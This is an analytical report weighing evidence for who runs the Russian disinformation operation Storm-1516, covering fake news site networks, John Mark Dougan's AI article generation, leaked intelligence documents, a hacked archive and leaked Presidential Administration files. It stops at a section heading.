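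VIGINUM's investigation of the GRU's role started from a Washington Post report, based on documents from a European intelligence service, that Khoroshenky was an officer of the GRU's Unit 29155 who funded and coordinated the operation. VIGINUM's analysts searched for him in public sources. In the programme of an October 2022 conference at a Moscow university, they found a Yuri Timofeyevich Khoroshevsky, deputy director of the CGE. Dougan and Korovin took part in the same conference.

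The analysts next searched for the same first name and patronymic with the surname Khoroshenky. Leaked Russian data listed a man with that name and gave the GRU's headquarters as his address. Investigative journalists have identified GRU officers, including members of Unit 29155, through the same mistake of listing the headquarters as an address. Still, this identification holds only if the two surnames belong to one person and the address is where he worked. The address also does not show which unit he belonged to.

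VIGINUM called Khoroshenky only a "potential" officer of Unit 29155, and wrote in its May 2025 study that it could not confirm that he or the unit took a direct part in Storm-1516. But in 2026 the Odessa Journal, summarising an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reported that VIGINUM had "determined" that Unit 29155 directly coordinates the operation. If VIGINUM has come to that view, it did so after the 2025 study.

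### The German election network

Journalists at CORRECTIV, a German investigative newsroom, exposed a network of about 100 fake news sites a month before Germany's February 2025 election. *Influence operation exposed* (Hock, Bernhard and colleagues, 2025) explains how they traced the whole network from a single false story.

A story that Germany had agreed to bring in 1.9 million Kenyan workers appeared on presseneu.de on 19 December 2024. Its supposed sources were paid articles in a Kenyan and a South African outlet. The site was still online, so the journalists could examine it. Its server also hosted two websites with a similar structure that no one had noticed before.

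The journalists and the Gnida Project searched for more sites with the same features. The registration records followed a pattern. The owners had combined random names with random addresses and used similar Gmail addresses, each set of which linked three websites. Many of the sites carried different AI-written versions of the same articles, which came from right-wing German media, pro-Russian blogs and RT's German service. The journalists found 102 domains in total. The operators had registered at least 99 of them in three waves since 19 November, after the collapse of Germany's governing coalition.

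The Gnida Project listed about 95 sites in *Storm-1516 operators are preparing for German election with new fake media network* and guessed that there were 100 in total. It noticed that every AI-written article had the same publication time, 9:00 UTC. The operators had made little effort to hide. They used three commercial hosts without Cloudflare, and only presseneu.de had the legal notice that German law requires. Most of the sites had not yet carried a planted story. The group told AFP, in *After U.S. election, Kremlin propagandist sets sights on German vote*, that the operators filled sites with harmless articles and activated the sites one at a time.

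No single detail is enough, but together they make a good case that one team built the network, because unrelated publishers are unlikely to invent owners in the same way and post at the same minute. The link to Storm-1516 depends more on the Kenyan story and the people who spread it. Michael Wittwer, a former far-right candidate, and Alina Lipp, whose Telegram channel has over 180,000 subscribers, were among those who repeatedly shared the operation's German stories early. Linvill looked at some of the sites for CORRECTIV and called them "clearly consistent" with Storm-1516. VIGINUM attributed more than a hundred of the new domains to CopyCop.

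It is not known whether anyone paid the German influencers. One of them, who posts as "Ganesha", said he had turned down a paid offer from a "patriotic shop" and hinted that the offer concerned a false sexual abuse story about Robert Habeck, the Green candidate for chancellor. A few days later he shared the Kenyan story and joked that neither Putin nor Trump had paid him.

The evidence linking the German sites to Dougan is weaker than the evidence linking them to the network. Pfaller, Schmid and Sadeghi (2025) wrote in NewsGuard's *Russian Propagandist Turns His Sights to German Election* that the sites were "apparently linked" to him and resembled his American network of 171 sites. Hock and colleagues wrote that the network behind the American sites "may also be responsible" for the German ones. A colleague with Dougan's software, or a successor who had learned his methods, might have produced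 much the same sites.

The website evidence does not link Dougan to the GRU. Hock and colleagues based that link on the Washington Post's documents and a US Treasury statement. NewsGuard said separately that it had evidence of Dougan's role in an operation involving the GRU, according to Reuters' *Russia-linked AI websites aim to dupe German voters, study finds* (2025). Dougan again denied working for the Russian government, which he called "a bunch of idiot bureaucrats who never get anything done". Germany made its own official accusation later.

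### Throwaway sites and the Moldovan election

In 2025 the operators began to make a new website for each story and then abandon it. This became their normal practice, according to the Gnida Project, though they still built large networks for important elections in Germany and later in Moldova. VIGINUM had found at least seven earlier domains that each served a single story, including one for a hotel in Courchevel that Zelensky had supposedly bought.

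The operators also began to steal the names and photographs of real journalists. The Record's *Russia-linked group spoofing European journalists to spread disinformation* lists France, Armenia, Germany, Moldova and Norway among the targets. According to The Insider's *Russian propaganda group Storm-1516 is using identities of real journalists*, the operators invented an outlet called "The EU Insider" for a story against Maia Sandu, Moldova's president, and published it under the name of a real journalist, Radu Dumitrescu.

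A site that carries only one story has no archive of reworded articles for investigators to compare, and it may share no server or registration details with the operators' other sites. Analysts then have to rely more on the accounts that share the story and the order in which it spreads. Those are also the parts of the method that another client could most easily hire or copy.

The Gnida Project found at least 175 websites connected with Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025. Some carried Storm-1516's stories, while others probably existed to amplify particular pro-Russian outlets. StratCom Moldova (2026), a state body, counted more than 250 "websites/web pages", a broader unit, which may explain part of the difference. The sites posed as Romanian and Moldovan news outlets.

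Several groups linked this campaign to Storm-1516, using different kinds of evidence. Alliance4Europe's *Still marching on(line)* refers to "behavioural patterns consistent with Storm-1516", a claim about style. Reset Tech, a research group whose study Newsday covered, cited methods as well as shared digital assets, which are usually better evidence. The G7 Rapid Response Mechanism, through which the G7 countries monitor foreign interference, recorded over 450 pieces of content against the election. Its members had high confidence that the content came from known Russian operations, including Storm-1516. NewsGuard counted 17 million views on X for Storm-1516's campaign, which *New Kremlin-Linked Influence Campaign Targeting Moldovan Elections Draws 17 Million Views* (Maitland, Lee and Roache, 2025) described only as "Kremlin-linked".

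StratCom Moldova went further and labelled the sites "CopyCop (GRU)". It attributed them to people affiliated with Russian state bodies, naming the CGE and the GRU as examples. It may have had intelligence to support this. The websites alone could hardly have been enough, since a fake Romanian news page would look the same whichever Russian organisation had paid for it.

### Who ran the websites from 2025

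The Gnida Project doubts that Dougan still ran Storm-1516's websites by then. In its May 2026 analysis, it called him a key contractor from at least late 2023 until late 2024, but found "no clear evidence" that he was involved in running the websites from 2025 onwards. It thinks he probably still helps make the stories, because his voice was recognisable in the narration of one campaign. Voices are weaker evidence than they were a few years ago because AI can now imitate them easily.

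Recorded Future's analysts still considered Dougan the likely coordinator in September 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Former Florida cop turned Kremlin operative, spreading Russian propaganda*. They reported about 300 new CopyCop sites that year. In *CopyCop Expands Russian Disinformation Campaigns with 300 New Fake Websites in 2025*, Apostol (2025) divides these into at least 200 sites created since March, targeting the United States, France, Canada and Armenia, and 94 targeting Germany.

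The Gnida Project's earlier work, *New John Mark Dougan's fake media network*, seems at first to support Recorded Future. It ties 36 American-looking news sites from early 2025 to Dougan quite convincingly. At a round table in Moscow on 27 January, he boasted that a server in his home produced almost 90,000 articles a month, and complained about his small budget. Two days later somebody registered 35 of the domains within minutes, all with the same pair of Cloudflare name servers (the machines that direct visitors to a site). The 36th, from February, used a pair typical of Dougan's personal projects. Dougan also linked to two of the sites on his Telegram channel and soon removed the links.

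But the group judged that he was using these sites for his own campaigns, not ones somebody had ordered. One story claimed that Zelensky had chosen Catherine Belton to smear Donald Trump. Dougan had a personal reason to attack Belton, the journalist who exposed his dealings with the CGE and the GRU. If the group is right, its two findings are compatible, because Dougan could have kept running fake news sites after he stopped running Storm-1516's.

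This complicates the attribution to the GRU. Even if a website were definitely linked to Dougan, that would not show that anyone had commissioned its content. And if other people took over the operation's websites in 2025, evidence about Dougan's earlier sponsors may not apply to them. The Gnida Project has become more cautious about the attribution. In June 2025 it described Storm-1516's campaigns as "ordered by CGE and GRU", but in May 2026 it wrote that the GRU's exact role was "not entirely clear".

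### The Baltic stories of 2026

DFRLab's September 2026 study illustrates how much investigators now depend on accounts. The four false stories about the Baltic states spread between 30 July and 17 August, and DFRLab wrote that X accounts with a known connection to Storm-1516 had "initiated or joined in spreading" them. Initiating a story is stronger evidence of a link to the people who made it, because an account that introduces a story probably got it from them, while one that joins in may only have seen it.

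The earliest posts that DFRLab found included some by @ROYALMRBADNEWS and one by @camaradamachado. The second account's name resembles Raphael Machado's, a Brazilian nationalist close to Dugin. VIGINUM had listed Machado among the people who amplified earlier stories. If the account is his, he has been spreading the operation's stories for years, which makes an innocent coincidence less likely.

DFRLab mentions military intelligence in the study's subheading and opening paragraph but cites no source in either place. A little further on, it cites Clemson and VIGINUM, but for the operation's ties to Prigozhin's organisation. DFRLab was therefore repeating an existing attribution without adding evidence for it.

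Its remark that the cloned sites fit a GRU pattern adds little to the evidence. Only two of the four Baltic campaigns used clones, and the best-known Russian cloning operation, Doppelganger, is run by the Social Design Agency, a contractor of the Presidential Administration.

Investigators have used traces like these to group the stories into one operation, connect it to Russia and identify Dougan as one of the people who worked on it, but the traces are unlikely to reveal a chain of command. A website has to be public to be useful, so its owner inevitably leaves records, but an officer can approve a story by telephone. VIGINUM came closest to finding a chain of command when it examined how quickly and regularly influencers from the Foundation to Battle Injustice and its offshoot, the BRICS Journalist Association, repeat new stories. It concluded that somebody giving orders had "probably"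 asked them to. The timing could suggest that somebody was giving orders, but not whether that person worked for the GRU.

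## Evidence from private documents and hacked messages

Outsiders have twice gained access to private records related to Storm-1516. In 2024 a European intelligence service showed the Washington Post documents about Dougan's work, and in November 2026 hackers published an archive taken from his devices. Both collections contain evidence that Khoroshenky paid for things Dougan needed, but they offer much weaker evidence of whom Khoroshenky was working for.

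### The Washington Post documents

Catherine Belton's article appeared in the Washington Post on 23 October 2024, about two weeks before the American election. The Sun Journal, a newspaper in Maine, reprinted it in full. Belton had reviewed more than 150 documents, most of them from March 2021 to August 2024. The intelligence service, which she does not name, had shared them to show how much Russia was interfering through Dougan, so it may have left out documents that complicated that account. Belton does not explain how the service obtained the documents or how the Post checked them.

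Belton found that Khoroshenky paid money directly into Dougan's Moscow bank account, starting in April 2022, and that the two men frequently met with Korovin. The CGE also paid Dougan and some other foreign journalists in Moscow. In March 2021, Korovin had already described himself and Dougan as "one team". Belton doesn't give the amounts, so it is unclear from her article whether Khoroshenky was covering Dougan's main costs or giving him small sums.

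Khoroshenky also sent Korovin tasks for Dougan and the other journalists, and told him how they should cover the war. He once wanted them to report "within one hour" that Russian troops had killed foreign mercenaries in Ukraine, and promised everyone a bonus afterwards. That counts as direction, since he set the subject, the deadline and the reward. But he was ordering war news, not a staged video with a fake witness, and Belton doesn't give the date.

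Dougan's wish for Russian citizenship also gave Korovin and Khoroshenky leverage over him. They supported his application, at least outwardly, while pointing out that he had few other options because the American authorities wanted him. He once became so frustrated that he talked of asking the Chinese embassy for help. He became a citizen in the summer of 2023, around the time of the first known Storm-1516 stories.

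In June 2019 Korovin wrote to the Russian Defence Ministry on his own initiative, proposing that the CGE organise "an internet war against the U.S. on its territory". The ministry is the GRU's parent body, and Korovin's letter came almost three years before Khoroshenky's first known payment to Dougan. Belton reports no reply. According to another document, Dugin's Eurasian movement was actively cooperating with the ministry by 2022.

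In the spring of 2024, Dougan's fake sites began to have trouble using Western AI systems, and he lost the domain of one site, the Chicago Chronicle. He too pressed Korovin for money, in his case to build a powerful server that could generate its own AI text. Khoroshenky made some of his payments after these problems began. When the server started up that summer, he told Korovin, "We will not be beaten." This is the best evidence in the documents that a supposed GRU officer supported Dougan's sites while Storm-1516 was running. It is evidence of funding rather than direction, because the server was Dougan's idea and his sponsors helped him carry it out.

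The server's importance to Storm-1516 is less clear. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi told Belton that it led to an explosion of new output, and that the network's views had grown from 37.7 million in May 2024 to 64 million by October. Both figures seem to be running totals since September 2023. If so, the network gained about 4.7 million views a month before May and about 5.3 million a month afterwards, a modest increase. The server produced text, but the stories that went viral mostly depended on videos. Recorded Future had found that the network's AI-written articles attracted little attention, so Khoroshenky may have been paying for the less effective part of the operation.

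The documents connect Korovin to the planted stories. After DC Weekly published the Cartier story in October 2023, Dougan boasted to Korovin about how widely other outlets had picked it up. Korovin evidently cared about the result, but the boast doesn't show that he ordered the story or knew about it in advance.

### What Dougan and Korovin say

Dougan told Belton by telephone that he was not behind DC Weekly, did not know Korovin or Khoroshenky, and had no connection with Russian military intelligence or the Russian government. "No one sends me money for anything," he said. He later claimed that he worked as an IT consultant for an American company and that somebody must have fabricated the documents. He added that if the sites were his, he would only be "fighting fire with fire", because the West was lying about everything.

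Korovin described himself as an academic interested only in ideas and philosophy. He dismissed the claims as scraps of information that somebody had combined by accident, most of them absurd, and said he was hearing many of them for the first time. His response is vaguer than Dougan's denial: in the reply that Belton prints, he does not deny having met or paid Dougan. Dugin called any suggestion of links to the GRU completely unjustified and said his movement had no official partnership with the Defence Ministry. Khoroshenky did not respond.

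The Gnida Project checked part of Dougan's denial against public material. Its members had been "really sceptical" that Korovin and the CGE were involved until they read Belton's article. They had already noticed that Dougan seemed to run the website of the Fidel Castro Foundation, a Moscow organisation for friendship with Cuba, and had wondered why. The group explained in *John Dougan's "Cuban" connection to Valery Korovin and CGE* that Korovin was one of the foundation's founders.

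The group then repeatedly found Dougan and Korovin together. Both were photographed at the foundation's launch party in 2021. At a conference on "internet wars" on 8 October 2021, Dougan filmed the speakers and Korovin called him "our photographer". In 2023 the foundation presented a book with articles by both men. They also took part in the same series of street protests over the arrest of members of Dugin's movement in Azerbaijan. Dougan's claim not to know Korovin was therefore false.

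This is useful corroboration because it comes from people who had doubted the connection and doesn't depend on documents that only an intelligence service could vouch for. But it doesn't show that one man paid the other for fake news sites, since they could have worked at the same conferences for years without any such payment.

Dougan went on Russian television to deny Belton's story, but nobody on the programme discussed specific names. The story doesn't seem to have embarrassed his associates much. In a photograph from the Castro Foundation's 2024 annual meeting, the Gnida Project spotted what looks like the Washington Post page with the article about Dougan and Korovin.

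### How the hacked archive came out

Hackers published the second collection on 10 November 2026, after The Insider and CORRECTIV had seen it. The Insider's account is *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026). CORRECTIV's full German version is *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* ("Your fight is on the information front") (Bernhard and Hock, 2026).

The hackers have not revealed who they are. Raw Story's *'Now we have the receipts'* (2026), an account of a Toronto Star column by Justin Ling, attributes the release to a pro-Ukrainian group calling itself BORSCHT. Lyndell links to an X account named @baldvolf, apparently a joke about Dougan's old website badvolf.com. CORRECTIV got its access from one person who wanted to remain anonymous. According to *Máme toho o Česku víc* ("We have more on the Czech Republic"), published by the Czech magazine Voxpot, the hackers declined to answer most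 of the magazine's long list of questions. They described the archive as a "mirror" of one man, faults included, and said they did not want to hurt him. They also hinted that they were holding some material back. CORRECTIV's source also said the data were incomplete.

The archive contains chats from several messaging services, emails, documents, photographs and browser data. CORRECTIV received it as a reconstruction of Dougan's desktop, with a simulation of the program he had written to mass-produce AI articles. This format is convenient for reporters, but a forensic examiner would prefer an exact copy of the disk, which might preserve signs that somebody had added or altered files.

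CORRECTIV's reporters checked samples and compared them with other data where they could. One person confirmed sending Dougan an email that appears in the archive. Ling was better placed to check the files because he had exchanged messages with Dougan himself. According to Raw Story, he found hundreds of their messages in the files, going back more than three years.

Dougan denies that the leak is genuine, according to Voxpot. His denial is hard to believe for the archive as a whole, because it would be very hard to invent years of correspondence that matches what the people at the other end remember. The checks are weaker evidence for any individual file, since someone could hide a false receipt among thousands of real messages. The people best placed to confirm the Khoroshenky messages are Khoroshenky and Dougan. Nothing reported so far suggests that anyone tampered with those messages.

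The archive also contains Dougan's private reaction to Belton's article, which differs from his public one. He wrote that he loved the photograph, and sent the article to all his friends and even people he barely knew. He became convinced that a close friend, the former British soldier Mike Jones, had leaked the information, and considered suing him. According to Lyndell, Dougan was furious. If these messages are real, they are strong evidence against his claim that Belton's documents were fabrications, because people don't usually look for the source of a leak if they think the documents were made up.

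### Money and errands in the archive

CORRECTIV traces Dougan's work for the CGE back to 2021, when its staff were planning a new foundation, very probably the Fidel Castro Foundation, and wanted him to look after the website and video streams. Bernhard writes that Dougan was getting by in Russia as an IT consultant at the time.

The proofs of payment that Hock found in the archive came from the recipient's computer and do not show whose money it was. Khoroshenky held the post of deputy director at the CGE, so he could have forwarded paid bills simply as part of the think tank's bookkeeping. If the post was only a cover, the GRU could have been passing its own money through the CGE, as the US Treasury has alleged. The CGE's own accounts might show which explanation is correct.

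The archive also includes a request from Khoroshenky, sent on the evening of 19 May 2022, for Dougan to post two links on Dougan's Telegram channel. One was to the channel of Tim Kirby, a presenter on Russian television, and the other was to Global American Review, a channel with fewer than 1,000 subscribers. Both led to stories about American laboratories in Ukraine and Georgia that were supposedly developing biological weapons. According to Lyndell, Dougan posted them at once.

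This is a dated instruction followed by matching work, but Khoroshenky was only politely asking Dougan to share two links, not commissioning a story. The exchange also took place 15 months before the first known Storm-1516 operation. It does establish that Khoroshenky could write to Dougan without going through Korovin and expect Dougan to act.

Lyndell also writes that Dougan became "a miniature cryptocurrency exchange for the GRU", and calls him a cutout, meaning a go-between who conceals who is behind a transaction. Dougan presumably converted between cryptocurrency and ordinary money for the service. This would tie him more closely to the GRU, but it would also make the payments harder to interpret. If he was changing money for Khoroshenky, some of the transfers into his bank account may have been one half of an exchange rather than payment for his work. This can't explain all of them,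 because Belton connected some of the payments with Dougan's need for an AI generator.

The little that is known about his finances suggests that nobody was paying him much. In July 2022, three months after Khoroshenky's first known transfer, Dougan needed to show the migration authorities that he had 165,000 roubles in the bank, which is about $2,000 at the 2026 exchange rate. He didn't have it. A friend he called "oligarch Igor" sent him 70,000 roubles so that he could get the bank statement. Lyndell's summary is that he received almost no money for everything he did. (He seems to have lived well enough later. By 2026 he had a house with six bedrooms, a Russian bath and a home cinema.)

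### Other services and other clients

Dougan was also in touch with the FSB, the domestic security service, and Lyndell calls him an informant for it. In June 2026 he recorded himself singing "Happy Birthday" to his FSB handler, according to Raw Story's account of Ling's column. According to earlier coverage of the archive, he boasted to an FSB handler about a release on the supposed biological laboratories by Tulsi Gabbard, Donald Trump's appointee as director of national intelligence. Ling also found that Dougan had regular contact with the Russian military.

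The archive shows Dougan on friendly terms with officers of both the FSB and the GRU, so a friendly relationship with an officer is not enough to prove that the officer's service controlled Storm-1516. It would be surprising if the FSB had ignored a foreigner who faced a criminal case at home and liked attention. Dougan's contacts with FSB officers don't show that they ordered any stories, but they make it harder to conclude that he worked only for the GRU.

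The English and Russian editions of The Insider's story describe Dougan's relationship with Russian intelligence differently. According to the English introduction, Russia's intelligence services were coordinating many of his activities. In the Russian original, *Неуловимый Джо* (2026) ("Elusive Joe"), he carried out tasks for the GRU and the FSB. Carrying out tasks implies taking orders, at least for those tasks. "Coordinating" could mean the same, or just that both sides kept each other informed. Neither wording means that the GRU decided what Storm-1516 did.

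Dougan also had a client outside Russia, Denisa Petriláková, a Czech specialist on China. Since February 2026 he had been running the Czech news site GNEWS.cz and four related sites for her. He moved them to new servers, built an app and set up automatic translation into eight languages. The money apparently came from China, according to Voxpot's *Peníze z Pekingu, správce z Moskvy* ("Money from Beijing, an administrator from Moscow"). GNEWS.cz republished articles from the state-owned China Media Group, and the Chinese embassy in Prague paid thousands of dollars for banner advertisements. The sites were apparently not a GRU operation, but an investigator who found them on Dougan's servers might well have attributed them to the GRU.

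Ling also describes a dashboard through which Dougan produced more than 20,000 articles for 45 fake news sites. That is far below the 90,000 articles a month he boasted of in January 2025, so he was exaggerating or the dashboard covers a short period. According to Raw Story, his instructions to the AI included a rule to write like a real person.

### How far the two collections agree

| | Washington Post documents | Dougan archive |
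|---|---|---|
| Supplied by | An unnamed European intelligence service | Anonymous hackers, whom Raw Story names as BORSCHT |
| Taken from | Not disclosed | Dougan's devices |
| Period | Mostly March 2021 to August 2024 | At least 2021 to June 2026 |
| Work for the CGE | From at least March 2021 | From 2021 |
| Payments involving Khoroshenky | Transfers to Dougan's bank account from April 2022 | Proofs of payment for the fake sites in 2022 and 2023 |
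| Amounts | Belton gives none | Hock gives none |
| Instructions | War coverage, through Korovin | Laboratory stories, sent directly to Dougan |

The same three men appear in both collections, in the same roles, and the dates are compatible. But the payments may not be the same. Belton describes money going into Dougan's account, while the proofs of payment that Hock describes were for the running costs of websites, which Khoroshenky could have paid directly to a hosting company. Without amounts and dates for individual transfers, nobody can match the two sets of payments.

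The collections agree most closely on the biological laboratories. According to Belton's documents, Dougan wanted to help train Russian troops in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, but Korovin told him he would contribute more to victory by promoting his report on the laboratories. In the hacked archive, Khoroshenky sent Dougan links about the laboratories in May. The Gnida Project found that on 2 June 2022, two weeks after Khoroshenky's message, Dougan spoke on a public panel about the supposed weapons programme at Russia's Civic Chamber, an official advisory body, and Korovin joined the discussion. Neither the hackers nor the intelligence service could have invented the panel, although a hacker could have forged a message to fit it.

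The two collections probably came from different sources. Belton's documents include Korovin's letter to the Defence Ministry and things that Khoroshenky wrote or said to Korovin. Dougan would not normally have had copies of these, so the service must have had access to somebody else's files, most likely Korovin's, or to their conversations. The archive came from Dougan's own devices. If so, the collections record two ends of the same relationship, and agreement between them is stronger evidence than it would be if both came from one mailbox.

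The people who obtained the two sets of material may not be independent of each other. Intelligence services sometimes release material through invented hacker groups, as the GRU did in 2016 with documents stolen from the Democratic Party. No evidence suggests that a European service was behind the 2026 release, but no one has ruled it out. If the same service was behind both releases, Ling's messages would still be real. The bigger concern would be selection, since one service could have decided both times which documents the public should see.

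### Who Khoroshenky is

The private material connects Dougan to a man who helped run a think tank. The man's payments count as GRU payments only if he is a GRU officer and was acting as one when he made them.

He appears in Belton's documents only as Yury Khoroshevsky. Two European security officials, speaking anonymously, told Belton that this was a cover name for Khoroshenky, a member of Unit 29155. The connection was originally based on their statement, not on a document. Belton does not say whether the officials worked for the service that had supplied the documents. If they did, the same service provided both the evidence of payment and the explanation of what it meant.

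VIGINUM found a leaked record that lists the GRU's headquarters as a man's address. The record did not come from Belton's officials, and it supports what they said about his employer but not about his unit.

The Gnida Project called him "essentially a ghost". The programme of the October 2022 conference also lists him as deputy director of the Eurasian Economic Club, but the club's website doesn't mention him. In the recordings, the group found only a card with his name, on the table between Korovin and Alexei Kiristaev, another CGE associate. The club gives the same Moscow office as its address. Its head, Mikhail Anisimov, uses the club to promote a drone manufacturer and a firm that imports goods despite sanctions. He has written about receiving Chinese drone makers at the office in January 2024, along with Defence Ministry experts.

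An officer under cover might well hold two titles and leave no other trace, but so might a minor employee whom the organisers listed to make the programme look fuller. The ministry's involvement with the office is better evidence that the people there had military contacts, although a firm selling drones in wartime would have such contacts anyway.

Most of the apparent further confirmations in reports on the hacked archive go back to the same source. Hock cites "prior media reports" for Khoroshenky's membership of Unit 29155. Voxpot cites European intelligence services and links to the Washington Post. Lyndell states the membership as fact, but the document linked in the same sentence is the conference programme, which is evidence for Khoroshenky's job at the CGE and not for his rank. Lyndell may have had other grounds, since The Insider's reporters know the unit well and have written about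 its hackers' WhisperGate attacks on Ukraine.

His messages fit a military officer's interests, but they don't establish that he was one. According to Lyndell, Unit 29155 had been promoting the laboratory story since 2018. By May 2022, however, promoting it was official Russian policy. The Defence Ministry had announced on 6 March that pathogens had been destroyed at laboratories in Poltava and Kharkiv. A think tank employee with no GRU connection could have sent Dougan the same links.

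Khoroshenky was probably a GRU officer. Two officials said he was, a leaked record also suggests it, and his instructions about the war would be unusual for someone whose employer officially advised companies on country risk. His membership of Unit 29155 is less certain, because the evidence here depends largely on two people whose names and employers we don't know.

### What the dates allow

Khoroshenky's first known payment to Dougan came 16 months before the first known Storm-1516 operation, which took place in August 2023. His request about the laboratories came a month after the payment. Many of the proofs of payment must also predate the operation, since he was sending them in 2022, but some may be later, because Hock gives no months for 2023.

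Khoroshenky was therefore paying at first to keep a set of websites going, because Storm-1516 did not yet exist. Dougan had relaunched DC Weekly, the most important site, in April 2021, a year before the first known transfer from Khoroshenky but only a month after Korovin called them "one team". Korovin may have been behind the relaunch, but the closeness of the dates is the only evidence for this.

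The early payments fit two explanations. In one, the GRU paid for the websites, found that reworded news attracted few readers, and ordered something more ambitious. In the other, outsiders brought the new method to websites that the GRU happened to be supporting. Prigozhin's organisation had already used parts of the method, and some of his staff were looking for work in the summer of 2023. The organisation also had a link to the CGE through Kiristaev. The Gnida Project discovered that he had written for RIA FAN, part of Prigozhin's media group, under the name Igor Lukyanov. He had quoted Dougan in several of his articles, and could have introduced the method without instruction from Khoroshenky.

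A message from the summer of 2023 about the change of method could show which of these histories is right. Belton's article gives only Dougan's side of that summer. He told Korovin that DC Weekly was getting hundreds of thousands of views a month, and praised the "superlative" quality of its AI articles. Both remarks came before the Cartier story and were about reworded news.

Unlike the payments from 2022, those from 2024 are good evidence that Khoroshenky knowingly helped to fund the operation's infrastructure. By the time he helped with the new server, Storm-1516 had been running for more than six months, several research groups had exposed it, and Dougan's sites were carrying its stories, so he almost certainly knew what he was supporting.

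Belton's documents end in August 2024, and the archive is the main private source for later events. Lyndell writes that by 2026, ten years after he arrived in Russia, Dougan was largely forgotten, complained about his earnings and kept offering his services to security officials who had grown tired of him. In March 2026, after the authorities began to block Telegram, he threatened to turn the public against the "Nazis" who ran the Russian communications regulator. Korovin told him it wasn't worth moving to Russia just to end up in prison, and suggested discussing it in person.

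Bernhard describes the same archive slightly differently, with Dougan in conflict with his employers but still part of Korovin's team, which meets every few weeks at the Moscow office. Both accounts could be true, since Dougan may have kept attending meetings after losing his influence. Korovin's message shows at least that the two men were on speaking terms in the spring of 2026.

Storm-1516 was growing while Dougan was busy with Czech websites. If the Gnida Project is right, he had not worked on the operation's own sites for a year. Other people must have been doing most of the work. If Khoroshenky was paying them too, the receipts would be on their computers, not Dougan's.

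## Leaked files on the Presidential Administration's role

Dougan's archive records the work of one contractor. In May 2026, six months before the archive came out, unknown hackers published files from a system that Russian officials shared with the Social Design Agency (SDA), the Moscow contractor behind Doppelganger. Two of the files are internal reports on false stories that analysts had already attributed to Storm-1516, and an official of the Presidential Administration discussed both stories in her private chats. These reports and chats are the main evidence that the GRU may not be the only body in charge of Storm-1516.

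### How the files came out

The hackers announced the break-in on X and posted a link to the files, according to Media.am's *Leaked SDA Files Show Hybrid Operations Against Armenia* (2026). Fact Investigation Platform (FIP), an Armenian fact-checking outlet, was the first to report on the files. Journalists at the news site Delfi Estonia also obtained them and shared them with the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP) and newsrooms in several countries.

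Bloomberg's reporters reviewed 73 files, dating from May 2023 to April 2026, for *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026). Many are proposals unrelated to Storm-1516, such as one for a clone of Wikipedia for Armenian readers. Others are reports on finished projects or screenshots of chats on VK Teams, a Russian equivalent of Slack.

Most of the files carry no SDA logo. European officials and researchers told Bloomberg that they believed the files were genuine, partly because the proposals resembled SDA documents made public in 2024. Baker and Bengani checked old internet records and confirmed that 42 websites visible in the screenshots had existed, almost all of them at one Russian address that appears in the leak. That would be hard to fake, but the check didn't cover the chats. Media.am warned that somebody could have mixed forgeries in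 with real documents, though it thought this unlikely. The SDA and the Presidential Administration did not respond to the journalists' questions.

### Why the account appears to be Zakharova's

Most people in the chats use aliases. The screenshots show the conversations from the view of a user called "Kristin Kiler", apparently a reference to Christine Keeler, the model at the centre of a British political scandal in the 1960s. A spreadsheet in the leak assigns this alias to Sofiya Zakharova, and colleagues in the chats call the user "Sofia". Zakharova heads an information technology department in the president's office (Blau 2026, *Leaked Kremlin Files Reveal Russian Plot to Spread Chaos Across Europe*). The European Union sanctioned her in 2024 for working directly with Ilya Gambashidze, the head of the SDA.

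The identification is fairly secure. A forger could have made the spreadsheet and the first name match, since both come from the leak, but the EU had connected Zakharova with the SDA two years earlier.

She clearly had authority over the SDA. She discussed funding, and on 24 July 2024 she told a colleague that "we're still waiting for the go-ahead from SVK", the initials of Sergei Vladilenovich Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff. After the earlier leak of SDA files, she drew up questions for Gambashidze, asking why he had taken notes at closed meetings and whether he worked for a foreign intelligence service. Another user sent her updates on how often Gambashidze came to the office, according to *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026).

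None of this concerns Storm-1516, and the link to it depends on who else used the system. The user directory includes people from outside the SDA, among them the head of the Internet Development Institute, a state-backed producer of online content. The Gnida Project thinks the server was probably used for all the foreign propaganda work that the administration controls. If so, a report stored on the server could have come from any of several organisations.

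### The two reports

The Gnida Project's argument starts with the two reports. One covers a story that Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, had bought a villa in Marseille for €3.1 million. The New Arab reported that the story first appeared on 29 May 2025 on Info du Jour, a fake French news site. The other covers a fake news video claiming that Zelensky had bought his mother a $3.2 million apartment in Dubai's Burj Khalifa. According to RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax*, the video was uploaded on 4 June 2025, and the report's metadata gives 9 June as its creation date. This part of the argument rests on documents that several newsrooms have described.

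The attribution of the two stories to Storm-1516 is an inference. The Gnida Project made it before the leak, so it can't have fitted the attribution to the files, which makes it more credible. After the leak, the project concluded that the Storm-1516 team had "certainly" written the reports. That conclusion is too strong, because an office that monitors the press for the Kremlin could also write a summary of how a story had spread.

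The reports' counts of contractors are the best evidence that the information came from inside the operation. The Dubai report credits 19 "project contractors" with more than 10 million views, out of a claimed total of 86 million, and separately describes large foreign bloggers who shared the video after its release. The Marseille report lists 17 contractors. Only somebody with access to the operation's arrangements would know which of the people posting were contractors, so whoever wrote the reports either worked on the campaigns or got figures from somebody who did.

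According to the documents, Zakharova discussed these reports with a user called "Edward Bernays", after the Austrian-American pioneer of public relations, but accounts of the exchange differ. The Gnida Project says Zakharova shared the reports with Bernays. According to FIP, whose account JAMnews summarised in *Leak reveals secret documents on Russia’s hybrid attacks against Armenia*, Bernays wrote to Zakharova about a "success in Armenia" and recommended that she read the full report.

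The direction matters because if Bernays sent the reports, he had access to Storm-1516's results and was informing an official about them. If Zakharova sent them, she had got them from somebody else, and Bernays may have had nothing to do with either story. FIP's version fits the rest of the conversation better, since Bernays regularly told Zakharova how other projects had gone. The Gnida Project may have worded its sentence loosely.

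If the Gnida Project attributed the stories correctly, then in either case somebody gave an official of the Presidential Administration a detailed internal account of two Storm-1516 campaigns. The group concludes that Storm-1516's activities are "at a minimum, coordinated with" Zakharova. Reports on finished campaigns show only that she was kept informed. The evidence for coordination comes from a different document, about a conference in Norway.

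### Who "Edward Bernays" might be

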